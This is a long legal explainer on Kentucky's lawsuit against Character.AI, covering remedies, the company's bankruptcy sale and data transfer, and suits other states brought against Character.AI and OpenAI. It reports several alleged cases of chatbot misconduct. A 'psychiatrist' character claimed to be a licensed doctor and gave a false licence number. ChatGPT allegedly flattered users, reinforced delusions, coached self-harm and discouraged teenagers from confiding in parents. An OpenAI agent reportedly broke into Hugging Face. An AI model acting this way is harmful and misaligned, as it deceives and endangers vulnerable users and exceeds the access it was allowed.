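The company can object that these benefits came from users, not from the state. Coleman answers that he is suing on residents' behalf as *parens patriae*, but he asks for the money to go "to the Commonwealth or as otherwise directed by the Court", so users might get none of it. The company can also point to its terms of service, because courts usually reject an unjust enrichment claim when a contract already covers the subject. That defence is weaker against children, who can usually cancel their contracts, and against anyone the company deceived into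 signing up.

Deciding how much the defendants should give up would also be difficult. Coleman asks in different places for their "profits", "proceeds" and "gains", which are not the same. Suppose that 1,000 Kentucky teenagers each paid $9.99 a month for a year. The company's proceeds would be $119,880, but its profit would be whatever remained after computing, staff and other costs, which could be nothing if the company spent more than it earned.

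The company would probably cite *Liu v. SEC*, a 2020 case in which the US Supreme Court limited a federal agency's disgorgement claims to net profits. The decision does not control Kentucky common law. It also allows courts to refuse to deduct expenses that served only the wrongdoing, which might help Coleman. He could argue that the company should not subtract the cost of building features he considers unlawful, though much of its spending also went on a service that adults used lawfully.

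The children's data is even harder to value. A court could ask what the company would have paid to license similar conversations, or how much the children's chats improved the model. Google's 2024 deal put a price on the technology, and the founders may have profited personally from the deal even if the company never made a profit. But to claim a share of that money, Coleman would have to show how much of the model's value came from Kentucky children's chats.

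Penalties may be an easier way to take away the company's gains. The 2026 section lets the judge or jury set a penalty to remove any benefit from the violation, so Coleman would not have to prove unjust enrichment separately. He would still need to show a wilful violation, and the penalty for each one would be limited to $2,000.

### What the injunctions would require

As drafted, the two injunctions would mostly order the defendants to obey the KCPA, which they already have to do. The Kentucky Attorney General says he wants to ensure that the technology "is safe going forward", but the complaint's request for relief lists no specific safeguards. The state does not ask the judge to shut down Character.AI or bar adults from it, or to require a particular age check, alerts to parents, the deletion of children's chats or the retraining of the model.

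Judge Shepherd would have to be more specific, because Kentucky's civil rules require an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, not just refer to the complaint. Without that detail, the company could not know, for example, whether it would violate the injunction if one harmful reply got past a good filter.

A specific order would also be easier to enforce. The penalty for breaching an injunction is up to $25,000 per violation, compared with up to $2,000 for an original violation, and the attorney general does not have to prove that the breach was wilful. If the judge required an age check for every new account and the company skipped 100, the penalty could reach $2.5 million, assuming each skipped check counted as a separate violation. The new counting rule covers only the $2,000 penalties, so the parties might have to argue again about how to count violations. The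 court would keep its power over the case to hear claims that the company had breached the order.

A detailed order might follow Coleman's criticisms of the product, most obviously by making the voluntary under-18 restriction permanent. The judge could also require effective age checks, regular tests of the filters and a prominent warning to parents. The order could bar characters from claiming professional licences, which prompted Pennsylvania's 2026 suit against the company.

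Settlements in other child safety cases have included specific terms. In January 2025 the maker of the video game *Genshin Impact* agreed to pay $20 million to settle a Federal Trade Commission case. It also agreed to stop selling randomised prizes, known as loot boxes, to players under 16 without a parent's consent, and to delete data collected from children under 13 unless their parents let it keep the data. In September 2025 Disney agreed to pay $10 million and to set up a programme to review whether its YouTube videos should carry a "made for kids" label.

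New Mexico's case against Meta is closer to Kentucky's because a state brought it under its own consumer law. In March 2026, a jury found thousands of violations and imposed $375 million in civil penalties. The state's attorney general also wanted the judge to order changes to Meta's platforms, including effective age verification. Thousands of violations can add up to a large total, but Kentucky's maximum penalty is $2,000 per violation, compared with $5,000 in New Mexico.

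A settlement could go further than a court order. Shepherd can impose only terms that address violations Coleman has proved, and the First Amendment limits how far the court can control what characters say. The company could agree to more, such as an outside auditor or a ban on romantic role-play with teenagers.

The first injunction concerns practices in Kentucky, so the company might comply by treating Kentucky users differently, or it might find it simpler to make the same changes everywhere. Both injunctions name the defendants' "successors" and "assigns" in an attempt to bind any new owner.

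### Requests missing from the final list

Coleman asks for restitution in Counts I and II but not in the prayer for relief, the complaint's formal list of requested remedies. Restitution repays consumers for their losses, unlike disgorgement, which takes the defendant's gains. A family that paid for a subscription because of a misleading safety claim might get its fees back, but one that used the free app would have no payment to recover.

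The two counts cite the KCPA's injunction and penalty sections as the basis for restitution. KRS 367.200 would better support it, because that section lets a court order the return of money or property paid out as a result of an unlawful practice. If the company had to refund subscription fees, it could fairly object to also disgorging the same fees to the state.

The prayer also omits the declaration about the KCDPA that Coleman requests in Count III. The declaration it includes covers only the KCPA and common law, and both injunctions concern the KCPA. Coleman also asks for civil penalties under Count IV, but the prayer lists them only for KCPA violations.

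The catch-all clauses probably cover these omissions if the case goes to trial. Kentucky's civil rules require judges to grant whatever relief the winning side is entitled to, even if that side did not request it in its complaint. The clauses cannot create a right to relief, so Coleman would still have to prove the underlying claims. Count III would also still face the objection that he sued without giving the required notice.

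The omissions from the prayer for relief could matter more if a defendant stopped defending the case and Coleman won by default. A default judgment cannot grant a different kind of relief, or a larger amount, than the plaintiff demanded. Coleman could point out that he made the requests in the counts, but amending the prayer to include them would be safer.

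## What has happened in the case since January 2026, and what does the bankruptcy change?

The public record of Kentucky's lawsuit shows only two clear steps. Attorney General Coleman filed the complaint on 8 January 2026, along with a request to seal the full version, and filed an unredacted version on 7 October. Five days later, Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware. The bankruptcy probably does not stop Kentucky from proving its case, but it makes any money the state wins much harder to collect. It may also soon give the chatbot a new owner that Kentucky has not sued.

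### The court record in Frankfort

No freely available docket or news report shows when the three defendants received the complaint, whether they asked Judge Shepherd to dismiss it, or whether he has held a hearing or made a ruling. Some of this may well have happened anyway, since Kentucky trial court filings are harder to find online than federal ones and reporters seldom cover routine steps.

Kentucky's civil rules give a defendant 20 days after receiving a complaint to respond, though the two sides often agree on more time. A defendant normally has 30 days to move a case to federal court. Such a move would have created a federal case file, which is easier to find, and there is no public sign of one, so the case is probably still in state court in Frankfort.

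It is also unclear how the unredacted complaint became public. The company may have agreed to drop the redactions by October, or Shepherd may have ordered the change.

Even if Character Technologies did ask Shepherd to dismiss the case, he might not have ruled yet. In Coleman's suit against TikTok, TikTok filed its motion to dismiss on 13 January 2025 and argued it that May. Both sides were still sending the Scott Circuit Court new material in November, and the judge ruled in February 2026, 13 months after the motion. At that pace, Shepherd would rule in April 2027 on a motion filed in March 2026.

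### Why the company filed for bankruptcy

The company had been preparing a deal for weeks before the unredacted complaint, which suggests that the complaint did not push it into bankruptcy, despite how close the dates are. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) mentions an agreement with Disney that included terms on exclusivity and prepayment. The agreement was dated 18 September, almost three weeks before Coleman's October filing.

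In *An Update on Character.ai*, the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". According to Bot Mutiny, the company told the court that its high costs, together with possible liabilities from litigation and its dealings with regulators, had left it without enough cash to continue in its present form. Kentucky's suit was one of those possible liabilities, but the company did not single it out.

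Running costs seem to have been the larger problem. The company had more than $50 million in debt and attributed its failure to high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, a rate of about $100 million a year, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) described a company that had made its product worse for users and was still burning through cash.

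The company told users it hoped to find a buyer who would keep the platform open, and that it would close the platform if it found none. In the meantime, the app and paid subscriptions continued as before.

### Disney's bid

Disney made the first offer, $20 million for a licence to some of the company's technology. The opening bidder in a bankruptcy auction, called a stalking horse, commits in advance to a price that other bidders must beat, which protects the seller from a very low result.

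A year earlier, Disney had sent a cease-and-desist letter demanding that Character.AI remove its characters, according to The A.V. Club's *Disney bidding on scraps of bankrupt AI company*. That demand is compatible with the new bid, although Tech Times UK's *Disney Wanted Its Characters Gone From Character.AI* (2026) contrasted the two. Disney objected to a company using its characters without permission or adequate control. With a licence to the technology, Disney could build chatbots of its own characters and set the rules for them.

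The licence never expires and is non-exclusive, so the company could still sell the same technology to someone else. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the licence covers code for training and safety but not finished models or user data. Disney would therefore not receive children's chats.

Disney's $20 million would also buy "certain Company claims", meaning the company's rights to sue others. Buyers sometimes want such claims to keep anyone from using them against the buyer later. These are the company's own claims, so Disney could not acquire Kentucky's case this way.

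### The auction

On 4 November, Judge Brendan Shannon, who oversees the bankruptcy (No. 26-11603), approved rules for the sale. Bids were due on 24 November and the auction was set for 1 December. The rules also let the company choose an opening bidder for the assets Disney did not want, including the app.

The company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which offered $10 million. The LLC had incorporated in Delaware on 13 November, one day before the company named it in court. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the company tried to keep the LLC's backer secret, but Shannon approved the opening bid only on condition that the company name the backer. It was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

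The company announced the results in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won the website, apps, brand and AI models with a bid worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney won its licence at the opening price. Immersive Holdings LLC is the backup buyer for the platform. Faisal puts its bid at $22.5 million plus non-cash items.

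Neither sale is final. Shannon moved the hearing on them from 3 and 4 December to 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete both around 31 December if he approves. The states that object have good reason to press their case at the hearing, because under the bankruptcy code an appeal usually cannot undo a completed sale to a good-faith buyer unless a court pauses the sale first.

### Does bankruptcy stop Kentucky's suit?

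When a company files for bankruptcy, the automatic stay immediately halts most lawsuits and debt collection against it, without a judge's order. This lets the company deal with all its creditors together instead of losing its assets to those who sue first. A parent with a pending suit against Character Technologies would normally have to put it on hold and file a claim in Delaware.

Under 11 U.S.C. 362(b)(4), the stay does not stop a state from starting or continuing a suit to enforce its "police and regulatory power", which includes laws that protect health, safety and consumers. Without this exception, a business could escape law enforcement by filing for bankruptcy.

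Judges generally use two overlapping tests to decide whether a suit qualifies. In the first, they consider whether the government is mainly protecting the public or mainly trying to get money from the bankrupt company's property. In the second, they consider whether it is enforcing public policy or settling private disputes over who owes what.

Coleman's claims under the KCPA should pass both tests. He wants to stop allegedly deceptive and unfair practices, and civil penalties exist to punish and deter them. In *Commerce Oil* (1988), the federal appeals court that covers Kentucky let Tennessee continue a pollution case against a bankrupt oil company, including the part that would set how much the company owed. A state can therefore ask for money and still qualify for the exception.

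Coleman's requests that look like debt collection are weaker. In a 2001 case, *Chao v. Hospital Staffing Services*, the same appeals court refused the exception to the US labour secretary because it thought the suit mainly served the private interests of unpaid workers. The company could compare that suit with Coleman's request for restitution, which would repay individual subscribers. It could say much the same about his unjust enrichment claim, which seeks the company's gains for the state. But Coleman also asks the court to change how the company treats children, and courts have often let regulators pursue both kinds of claim together.

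Either judge may have to decide whether the exception applies. The company could tell Shepherd that the stay covers the case, and Coleman would dispute that. The company could also ask Shannon for a separate order pausing the suit even if the exception applies. In 2019 the judge in the bankruptcy of Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, issued such an order against states suing over opioids. Purdue argued that fighting so many suits would use up money meant for its creditors. Character Technologies could argue the same, though it faces far fewer state suits.

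The bankruptcy also gives the company no easy new way to move the case to federal court. Federal law lets parties move many bankruptcy-related lawsuits out of state court, but it expressly excludes a government's suit to enforce its police or regulatory power.

No public report describes a ruling on how the stay applies to Kentucky's case. That question may matter less than the fact that the company is selling everything it owns, which gives it little reason to spend heavily on a trial in Frankfort.

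### Winning a penalty and collecting it

The exception allows the "enforcement of a judgment other than a money judgment". So Kentucky could enforce an injunction during the bankruptcy, even if obeying it cost the company money. In *Penn Terra* (1984), the federal appeals court that covers Delaware let Pennsylvania make a bankrupt coal company clean up its mines, because ordering a company to repair damage is different from ordering it to pay a debt.

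Kentucky could get a judgment fixing the amount of a penalty, but it could not enforce that judgment by, for example, seizing the company's bank account. It would have to file a claim in Delaware and wait with the other creditors.

Penalties tend to be among the last debts paid in bankruptcy. If the company moved to Chapter 7, in which a business closes and its remaining assets are divided, lenders with collateral would be paid first, followed by the costs of the bankruptcy and certain wages and taxes, then ordinary creditors. Penalties that do not compensate for a financial loss would come next, ahead only of interest and shareholders.

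If $20 million were left for ordinary creditors owed $40 million, each would get 50 cents on the dollar, and a state owed a $1 million penalty would get nothing. The reasoning is that a penalty is supposed to hurt the wrongdoer, but paying it at this stage would take money from the wrongdoer's unpaid suppliers.

Chapter 11 does not apply this ranking automatically. But each creditor who votes against a Chapter 11 plan is entitled to at least what Chapter 7 would have given it, so ordinary creditors could object to a plan that paid penalties at their expense. Restitution would rank higher than penalties because it repays real losses. Disgorgement's rank is less certain, since Coleman wants the money for the state and not necessarily for the people who paid it.

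The auction is unlikely to raise enough to leave anything for the penalties. The two winning bids total $44.7 million in cash, less than the debts the company reported when it filed for bankruptcy. The platform's buyer is also offering more than $7 million in other value, and if this includes taking over some debts, fewer creditors will be left to pay. But if the company's losses continued at the earlier rate, it would have lost another $21 million to $24 million between 12 October and 31 December. Its bankruptcy lawyers and bankers also have to be paid before ordinary creditors.

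Chapter 11 does not cancel the remaining debts of a company that sells all its assets and stops doing business. Kentucky's penalty would still legally exist, but the company that owed it would have no assets or business left.

### Why the founders are still exposed

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas have not joined the company's bankruptcy filing, and the automatic stay ordinarily protects only the party that filed. Coleman can continue suing them and, if he wins, collect from their own money. They matter more as defendants than they did in January because they may be the only ones able to pay a large judgment. Coleman would still have to show that a Kentucky court has jurisdiction over them.

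They could ask Shannon to extend the stay. Courts sometimes do this when a suit against an executive is really a suit against the company, such as when the company has promised to cover the executive's legal costs and any judgment. Such promises are common, but no public report shows what Character Technologies promised its founders. Even if it made such a promise, the founders might get little more than another unsecured claim against a company short of cash.

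Coleman could also lose control of his alter ego claim, which would make the founders liable for everything the company did. Some federal courts treat a general claim of this kind as the bankrupt company's property because it would help all creditors, not just one. If Shannon agreed, the company might control the claim and could settle it. Coleman would keep his claim that each founder personally took part in deceiving or mistreating Kentuckians.

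The company's bankruptcy plan also cannot release the founders, Shazeer and De Freitas, from Kentucky's claims unless the state agrees. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled in Purdue Pharma's bankruptcy that a plan cannot release people who are not bankrupt from claims against them without the claimants' consent. The plan in that case would have shielded the Sackler family, which owned Purdue, from opioid claims in return for billions of dollars.

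### What Kentucky has done in the bankruptcy court

Two days after the bankruptcy filing, 39 states and the District of Columbia told Shannon that the company had unresolved problems with safety, privacy and regulators. Kentucky was one of those states, according to both the Illinois Attorney General and Bot Mutiny.

The states filed a notice of interest and reservation of rights to tell the court their concerns and preserve their right to act later. The notice was not a lawsuit or a formal objection to a sale, and the states did not ask for money in it. Like Coleman in Frankfort, they objected that the limits on minors' chats were voluntary, and warned that a buyer could reverse them.

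The states went further in November, formally objecting to the sale as the company prepared to auction the chats. Florida, Maryland and Missouri had joined by then, and Kentucky was still among the 41 states and the District of Columbia that Giella names in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

Neither filing is a claim for what the company might owe Kentucky under the KCPA. No public report shows that Coleman has filed one, but he has until about 10 April 2027, because the bankruptcy code gives governments 180 days from the start of a case. He could file before winning a judgment, for an amount still to be decided, and Shannon could estimate that amount if waiting for a trial in Frankfort would delay the bankruptcy too long.

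### Could an injunction bind the new owner?

The company is selling its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". A buyer will pay more for a business if it does not inherit the seller's lawsuits, and the higher price is supposed to benefit the creditors. In 2003, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware interpreted the power to sell assets this way broadly, letting American Airlines buy the airline TWA's assets free of discrimination claims by TWA's employees. The employees had to seek payment from what remained of TWA.

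If Shannon approves the sale on similar terms, Kentucky probably could not make the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, pay for deceptive statements that Character Technologies made in 2024. But from the day it took over, Smirks and Pangs would be responsible for its own marketing and age checks, and for whatever its chatbots wrote to children in Kentucky. Coleman could sue it under the KCPA, and the new rule for counting violations, in force since April 2026, would apply to everything it did.

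The injunction is more difficult. Coleman asked for an injunction that would bind the company's successors, but as far as the public record shows, Shepherd has not issued any injunction, so the buyer has no order to inherit. After the sale, an order against Character Technologies would apply to a company that no longer ran a chatbot. An order against the founders would do little more, since they left in 2024.

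Coleman could ask Shepherd to add the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, to the case as the platform's new owner. Smirks and Pangs would answer that it bought the assets free of Kentucky's claims, and might return to Shannon to enforce that protection. Coleman could avoid this dispute by filing a new suit over the buyer's own conduct, but would first need evidence of what the buyer had done.

Getting safeguards into the sale order now would be simpler for the states. Shannon could approve the sale only if the buyer keeps the under-18 restriction and checks ages, and the buyer might accept those terms to end the states' objection. The company says the buyer will keep safety and privacy standards as high as its own. That promise is unlikely to satisfy Coleman, because Kentucky's case is that those standards were low.

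### What happens to users' chats?

The company says it is not selling users' chats to a data buyer and will transfer them to Smirks and Pangs only so that users can keep their characters and conversations. The distinction is fair, because a companion app would lose much of its appeal if everyone's past chats disappeared. But Smirks and Pangs would still hold the records, and its plans for them could change.

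Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, pointed to a weakness in the agreement that Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November. The buyer's promises about users' privacy ended when the sale closed, which is when the buyer would receive the data. Any lasting duty to users would therefore have to come from the judge's order, later changes to the agreement, or ordinary privacy law.

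Bankruptcy law has specifically restricted such sales since 2005. If a company's privacy policy forbids it to transfer personal information to outsiders, it can sell that information only in a way that fits the policy, or with the judge's approval after a consumer privacy ombudsman has had a chance to advise. The ombudsman is an independent expert who can explain what users would gain or lose and suggest ways to limit the harm. The judge cannot approve the sale if someone shows that it would break other laws.

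The company and the states disagree about what the policy allowed. According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), the company argued that the policy already permitted the transfer. Constantin (2026) reported in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the states said the company had promised users it would never sell their data. Both could be partly right if the policy ruled out selling data in the ordinary course of business but allowed it to move with the company.

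The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that monitors bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous" in a filing on 27 October and asked for an ombudsman. According to Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026), the office also wanted the company to document earlier versions of the policy and how it had told users about changes. That record could support Coleman's claim that the company reused children's data for new purposes.

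On 30 October Shannon encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one. He later ordered an ombudsman to review any sale involving user data, according to a statement by North Carolina's attorney general. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) described that statement on 2 December. No public report yet gives the ombudsman's conclusions.

The company has since made one large concession, saying on 2 December that no under-18 users' accounts or data would go to Smirks and Pangs. This answers much of the states' objection for accounts with a declared age under 18, but it leaves three gaps.

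The company can leave out only the children it can identify. If a 13-year-old signed up as an adult and the newer age checks missed her, her chats would be transferred with the adults'. Someone who was 16 in early 2024 is now an adult, and the company has not said whether it would hold back what he wrote as a child. The buyer is also getting the AI models, which the company may have trained on children's chats. Jones wanted Shannon to pause the sale until he knew how the company had built the models and whether it had the right to use the data.

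The 2025 bankruptcy of the genetic testing company 23andMe suggests how Shannon might deal with the rest. Many states objected to the sale of customers' genetic data without the customers' express consent. The judge in that case appointed an ombudsman, and the winning bidder, a nonprofit led by the company's co-founder, agreed to keep the existing privacy policy and let customers delete their data. The judge then approved the sale, although several states still objected. Character.AI's users can also delete their accounts, but many former users will not know about the sale.

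Deleting the data would also create a problem for Kentucky, because the company's records are Coleman's best chance of finding harmful chats with children in the state. Smirks and Pangs will not take the accounts that matter most to him, and a company that is closing down has little reason to keep paying to store them. The company has a duty to preserve evidence for a pending lawsuit, but Coleman would be safer with a term in the sale order that keeps the children's records intact, out of commercial use and available to the court in Frankfort.

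## Was Kentucky the first state to sue, and what did others do?

Kentucky appears to have been the first US state to sue a chatbot company over harm to children. Families had sued Character Technologies more than a year earlier, and other states had already opened investigations. Since January 2026, at least one more state has sued the company, and at least nine have sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

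### What "first" means

Howlett reported that Coleman's office said Kentucky was the first state to sue an AI chatbot company that had preyed on children and led them to self-harm. This wording presents the accusation as fact, but the claim to be first seems sound. Swift (2026), in *Kentucky suit against Character.AI is first state-level case over chatbots in US*, attributed that claim to the state and called the case a "regulatory suit", which distinguishes it from the families' cases.

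Utah sued Snap in June 2025, before Kentucky's lawsuit, partly over My AI, a chatbot inside the Snapchat app. Two defence lawyers from the firm O'Melveny therefore went too far when they wrote for Bloomberg Government in May 2026 that Kentucky had brought the first state action against an AI chatbot. Kentucky's narrower claim, to be the first state to sue an AI chatbot company, still holds because Snap is a social media company and the chatbot was only one part of Utah's case.

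Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, and two Texas families sued that December. One child was nine when she first used Character.AI and allegedly saw "hypersexualized content", according to Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* (2024). The other, a 17-year-old, had complained to a chatbot about limits on his screen time, and it allegedly replied that it sympathised with children who kill their parents.

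### Investigations and warning letters

Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton opened an investigation in the same week as the Texas families' suit. The investigation covered Character.AI and 14 other companies, including Reddit, Discord and Instagram, according to GigaLaw's *Texas Investigating Character.ai, Other Services Over Policies for Minors* (2024). Paxton relied on two state laws. One bars online services from sharing or selling a minor's identifying information without a parent's permission and requires them to give parents privacy tools. The other requires companies to give notice and get consent before using minors' personal data. These laws overlap with the privacy counts in Coleman's complaint but not with his main claim about safety promises.

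Paxton's next inquiry was closer to that claim. In August 2025 he began investigating whether Character.AI and Meta had misled children into thinking their chatbots offered real mental health support (JURIST, *Texas launches inquiry into deceptive advertising and privacy risks*, 2025). PPC Land reported that he sent civil investigative demands, which are formal orders to hand over information before any lawsuit. He asked about data collection, AI training and safeguards for minors.

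The Illinois Attorney General said that his state and others began investigating Character.AI after the 2024 wrongful death suit. He did not name the other states or say exactly when they started.

The National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of State Attorneys General Issues Letter to AI Industry Leaders* (2025) announced a joint letter to the industry on 25 August 2025. According to Bloomberg Government, 44 attorneys general alleged in the letter that leading AI companies' chatbots had sexualised conversations with minors and made eating disorders seem normal.

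In December, 42 attorneys general sent another letter. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) lists OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the recipients, and Character Technologies also received the letter. The attorneys general demanded safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs", meaning replies that flatter users or feed their false beliefs, and warned of possible civil and criminal liability. Kentucky sued about a month later.

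Neither letter created a legal duty, but the letters could help a state prove a wilful violation, because a company that ignores a specific warning will find it harder to claim an innocent mistake. They help Coleman only a little, since most of the conduct he describes came before August 2025.

### The families' settlements

The families' settlements with Character Technologies and Google became public the same week Kentucky sued. They covered Garcia's case in Florida and other families' cases in Colorado, New York and Texas. Michigan Public's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI over claims chatbot posed as doctor* (2026) reports that the parties did not disclose the terms, so it is not known how much the families received or whether the company agreed to change its product.

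In a joint statement with the families' law firm, Character.AI said it had taken "innovative and decisive steps" on AI safety and teenagers. The company might like to quote this in Frankfort, but it would be weak evidence because the two sides write such statements as part of ending a dispute. Coleman would also have trouble using the settlement, because Kentucky's rules of evidence generally stop a plaintiff from using one to prove that the settling party did something wrong.

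The families' settlement is a contract that Kentucky did not sign, so it does not bind the state. The families could give up their own claims to compensation, but not the claims that the Kentucky Attorney General brings on the state's behalf.

The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar question in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002). It held that an employee's agreement to take any dispute with his employer to private arbitration did not stop a federal agency from suing the employer. It added that if the employee had accepted a settlement, the agency could recover less on his behalf. By the same reasoning, a family that had settled could not collect twice through Coleman's request for restitution, but the settlement would not affect his requests for penalties and an injunction.

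The settlements deprived Coleman of some possible evidence. If Garcia's case had gone to trial, the company's executives might have had to testify publicly about what they knew, and Coleman's lawyers could have compared that testimony with the company's safety statements.

### Coleman's other suits

The Character.AI suit is one of several that Coleman has brought against online platforms. He had already sued TikTok under the KCPA in October 2024, and the game platform Roblox in Madison Circuit Court a year later. MCAC's *Kentucky attorney general sues Roblox alleging a “playground for predators”* summarised the 68-page Roblox complaint, in which he alleges that the company knowingly enabled the sexual exploitation of children and that predators use its in-game currency to lure them.

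In separate suits, Coleman blames Roblox for exposing children to dangerous adults and TikTok for an app he says is addictive. But in the Character.AI case, he objects to messages that the company's own software wrote.

Kentucky also joined other states in a large federal case against Meta in 2023, before Coleman took office. *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, said a suit by Kentucky, Colorado and New Jersey led to a $16.7 billion settlement in August 2026. *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune, put the settlement at $18 billion and said it ended a trial over teenagers' social media addiction and settled claims by nearly every state. Meta also agreed to stronger safety measures for children on Facebook and Instagram.

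Either figure is far more than Kentucky could hope to collect from a bankrupt chatbot company, but the outcome shows that such suits can produce both money and product changes when the defendant can afford to pay.

### Pennsylvania's suit over a fake psychiatrist

Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies on 1 May 2026 and announced the suit four days later. The plaintiff is the State Board of Medicine, part of the Pennsylvania Department of State, rather than the state's attorney general. The board's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) makes a single claim, that the company practised medicine without a licence.

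An investigator opened a free account from Harrisburg, searched for "psychiatry" and found many characters. He chose "Emilie", whose profile read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had interacted with this chatbot about 45,500 times by 17 April. He told it that he felt sad, empty and tired. It mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked if it could assess whether medication might help, it said this was "within my remit as a Doctor". Later it gave him the false licence number.

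This case is much narrower than Kentucky's. It concerns what one character told one adult and does not involve children. It is also simpler to prove, because Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act lets the board stop unlicensed practice without proving injury, deception or wilfulness. The act requires the court to issue an injunction if it finds a violation.

The difficult question is whether the company practises medicine when its software plays a doctor. A spokesperson told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public, that the characters are fictional, and that notices tell users to treat everything the characters say as fiction and not to rely on them for professional advice. That would make the company like the producer of a hospital drama, except that a television actor does not ask viewers about their symptoms and offer to assess them. The act also covers anyone who claims to be authorised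 to practise. Emilie's statements fit that description well, provided the court treats them as the company's own.

Pennsylvania asks only for an order to stop, so the company's lack of money matters less there than in Kentucky, and the sale of the platform matters more.

### The suits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The state's attorney general also claimed to be first, in an announcement titled *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. His claim does not conflict with Kentucky's, because the two states sued different companies. Uthmeier alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while hiding serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings.

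On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI, each in its own state court: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026), they allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and seemingly compassionate to win users' trust. They say it then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some users to harm themselves or others. Arizona adds that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from sharing it with their parents.

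Much of this resembles Coleman's case, but other states also make complaints unrelated to children or conversation, and Kentucky does not have to prove anything comparable. The eight states cite OpenAI's autonomous agents, one of which broke into the AI company Hugging Face in an incident discovered in July. Idaho's lawyers wrote of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse".

| Suit | Defendants | Main legal theories | What the state wants |
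|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, January 2026 | Character Technologies and its two founders | Consumer protection, privacy, unjust enrichment | Injunctions, civil penalties, disgorgement |
| Pennsylvania, May 2026 | Character Technologies | Unlicensed practice of medicine | Injunction |
| Florida, June 2026 | Five OpenAI companies and Altman | Consumer protection, negligence, strict liability, fraud, public nuisance | Injunction, civil penalties, damages, disgorgement |
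| Eight states, October 2026 | OpenAI | Consumer protection, public nuisance; also children's data in Arkansas and Montana | Changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties, damages, limits on self-improving AI |

According to PPC Land (2026), Florida's suit contains ten claims and carries a maximum penalty of $10,000 per violation, five times Kentucky's usual maximum.

Florida and the eight other states allege a public nuisance, which is conduct that unreasonably interferes with the community's health or safety. States used this theory against opioid makers because it lets courts order a defendant to pay to repair widespread harm. The theory is also risky, since courts may not accept it. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law did not cover the marketing of a lawful product. By leaving nuisance out, Coleman gave up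 a possible way to recover more money but avoided having to show that chatbots damaged public health across Kentucky.

OpenAI responded much as Character Technologies had. Its spokesperson listed parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). West Virginia's attorney general, JB McCuskey, said there was "no age verification" and no guardrails for conversations about suicide. His claim is as sweeping as the one in Coleman's January announcement about a "total lack" of such checks.

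OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, and Fortune noted that everything the eight states allege may have happened before then. Common Sense Media said in October that some of that version's protections did not work as intended. As in the Kentucky case, a court deciding whether to order changes will need to know how the current product behaves.

### Did Kentucky's suit influence the others?

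Lawyers expected other states to follow Kentucky. In February 2026, Joanna Forster of the law firm Crowell & Moring predicted "a kind of crescendo effect" in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026). Lawyers at O'Melveny called Kentucky's complaint a template that other states could adapt. They noted that the private firm working for Kentucky had also helped lead the opioid and social media cases, which spread to many states.

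More suits followed Kentucky's, but that does not show that Kentucky caused them. Pennsylvania's petition does not mention Kentucky's case and uses a different kind of law. The eight states rely on consumer protection acts, as Coleman does, but states were using those acts against technology companies long before he sued Character.AI. The Meta settlement, seven weeks before the October suits, may have encouraged them more than Kentucky's case did.

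The clearest sign that Kentucky's suit influenced other states is in the bankruptcy case. Bot Mutiny reported that when 40 attorneys general filed their notice in Delaware, they cited Kentucky's complaint for the number of accounts held by minors. Coleman's suit therefore gave other states evidence, but the citation doesn't show whether it prompted them to sue.

### Regulation by lawsuit

Kentucky and most of the other states are using old, general laws to control a new product. The main argument for this is speed. Kansas Attorney General Kris Kobach said that Congress had deliberated about AI for more than a year while OpenAI harmed Kansans. He added, "State attorneys general have the power to move quickly to protect consumers" (Carolino, 2026, *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia*). EPIC, a privacy group, said of Florida's suit, "No law has an AI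 exemption." If a toy maker may not lie about safety, it is hard to see why a chatbot company should be allowed to until a special statute is passed.

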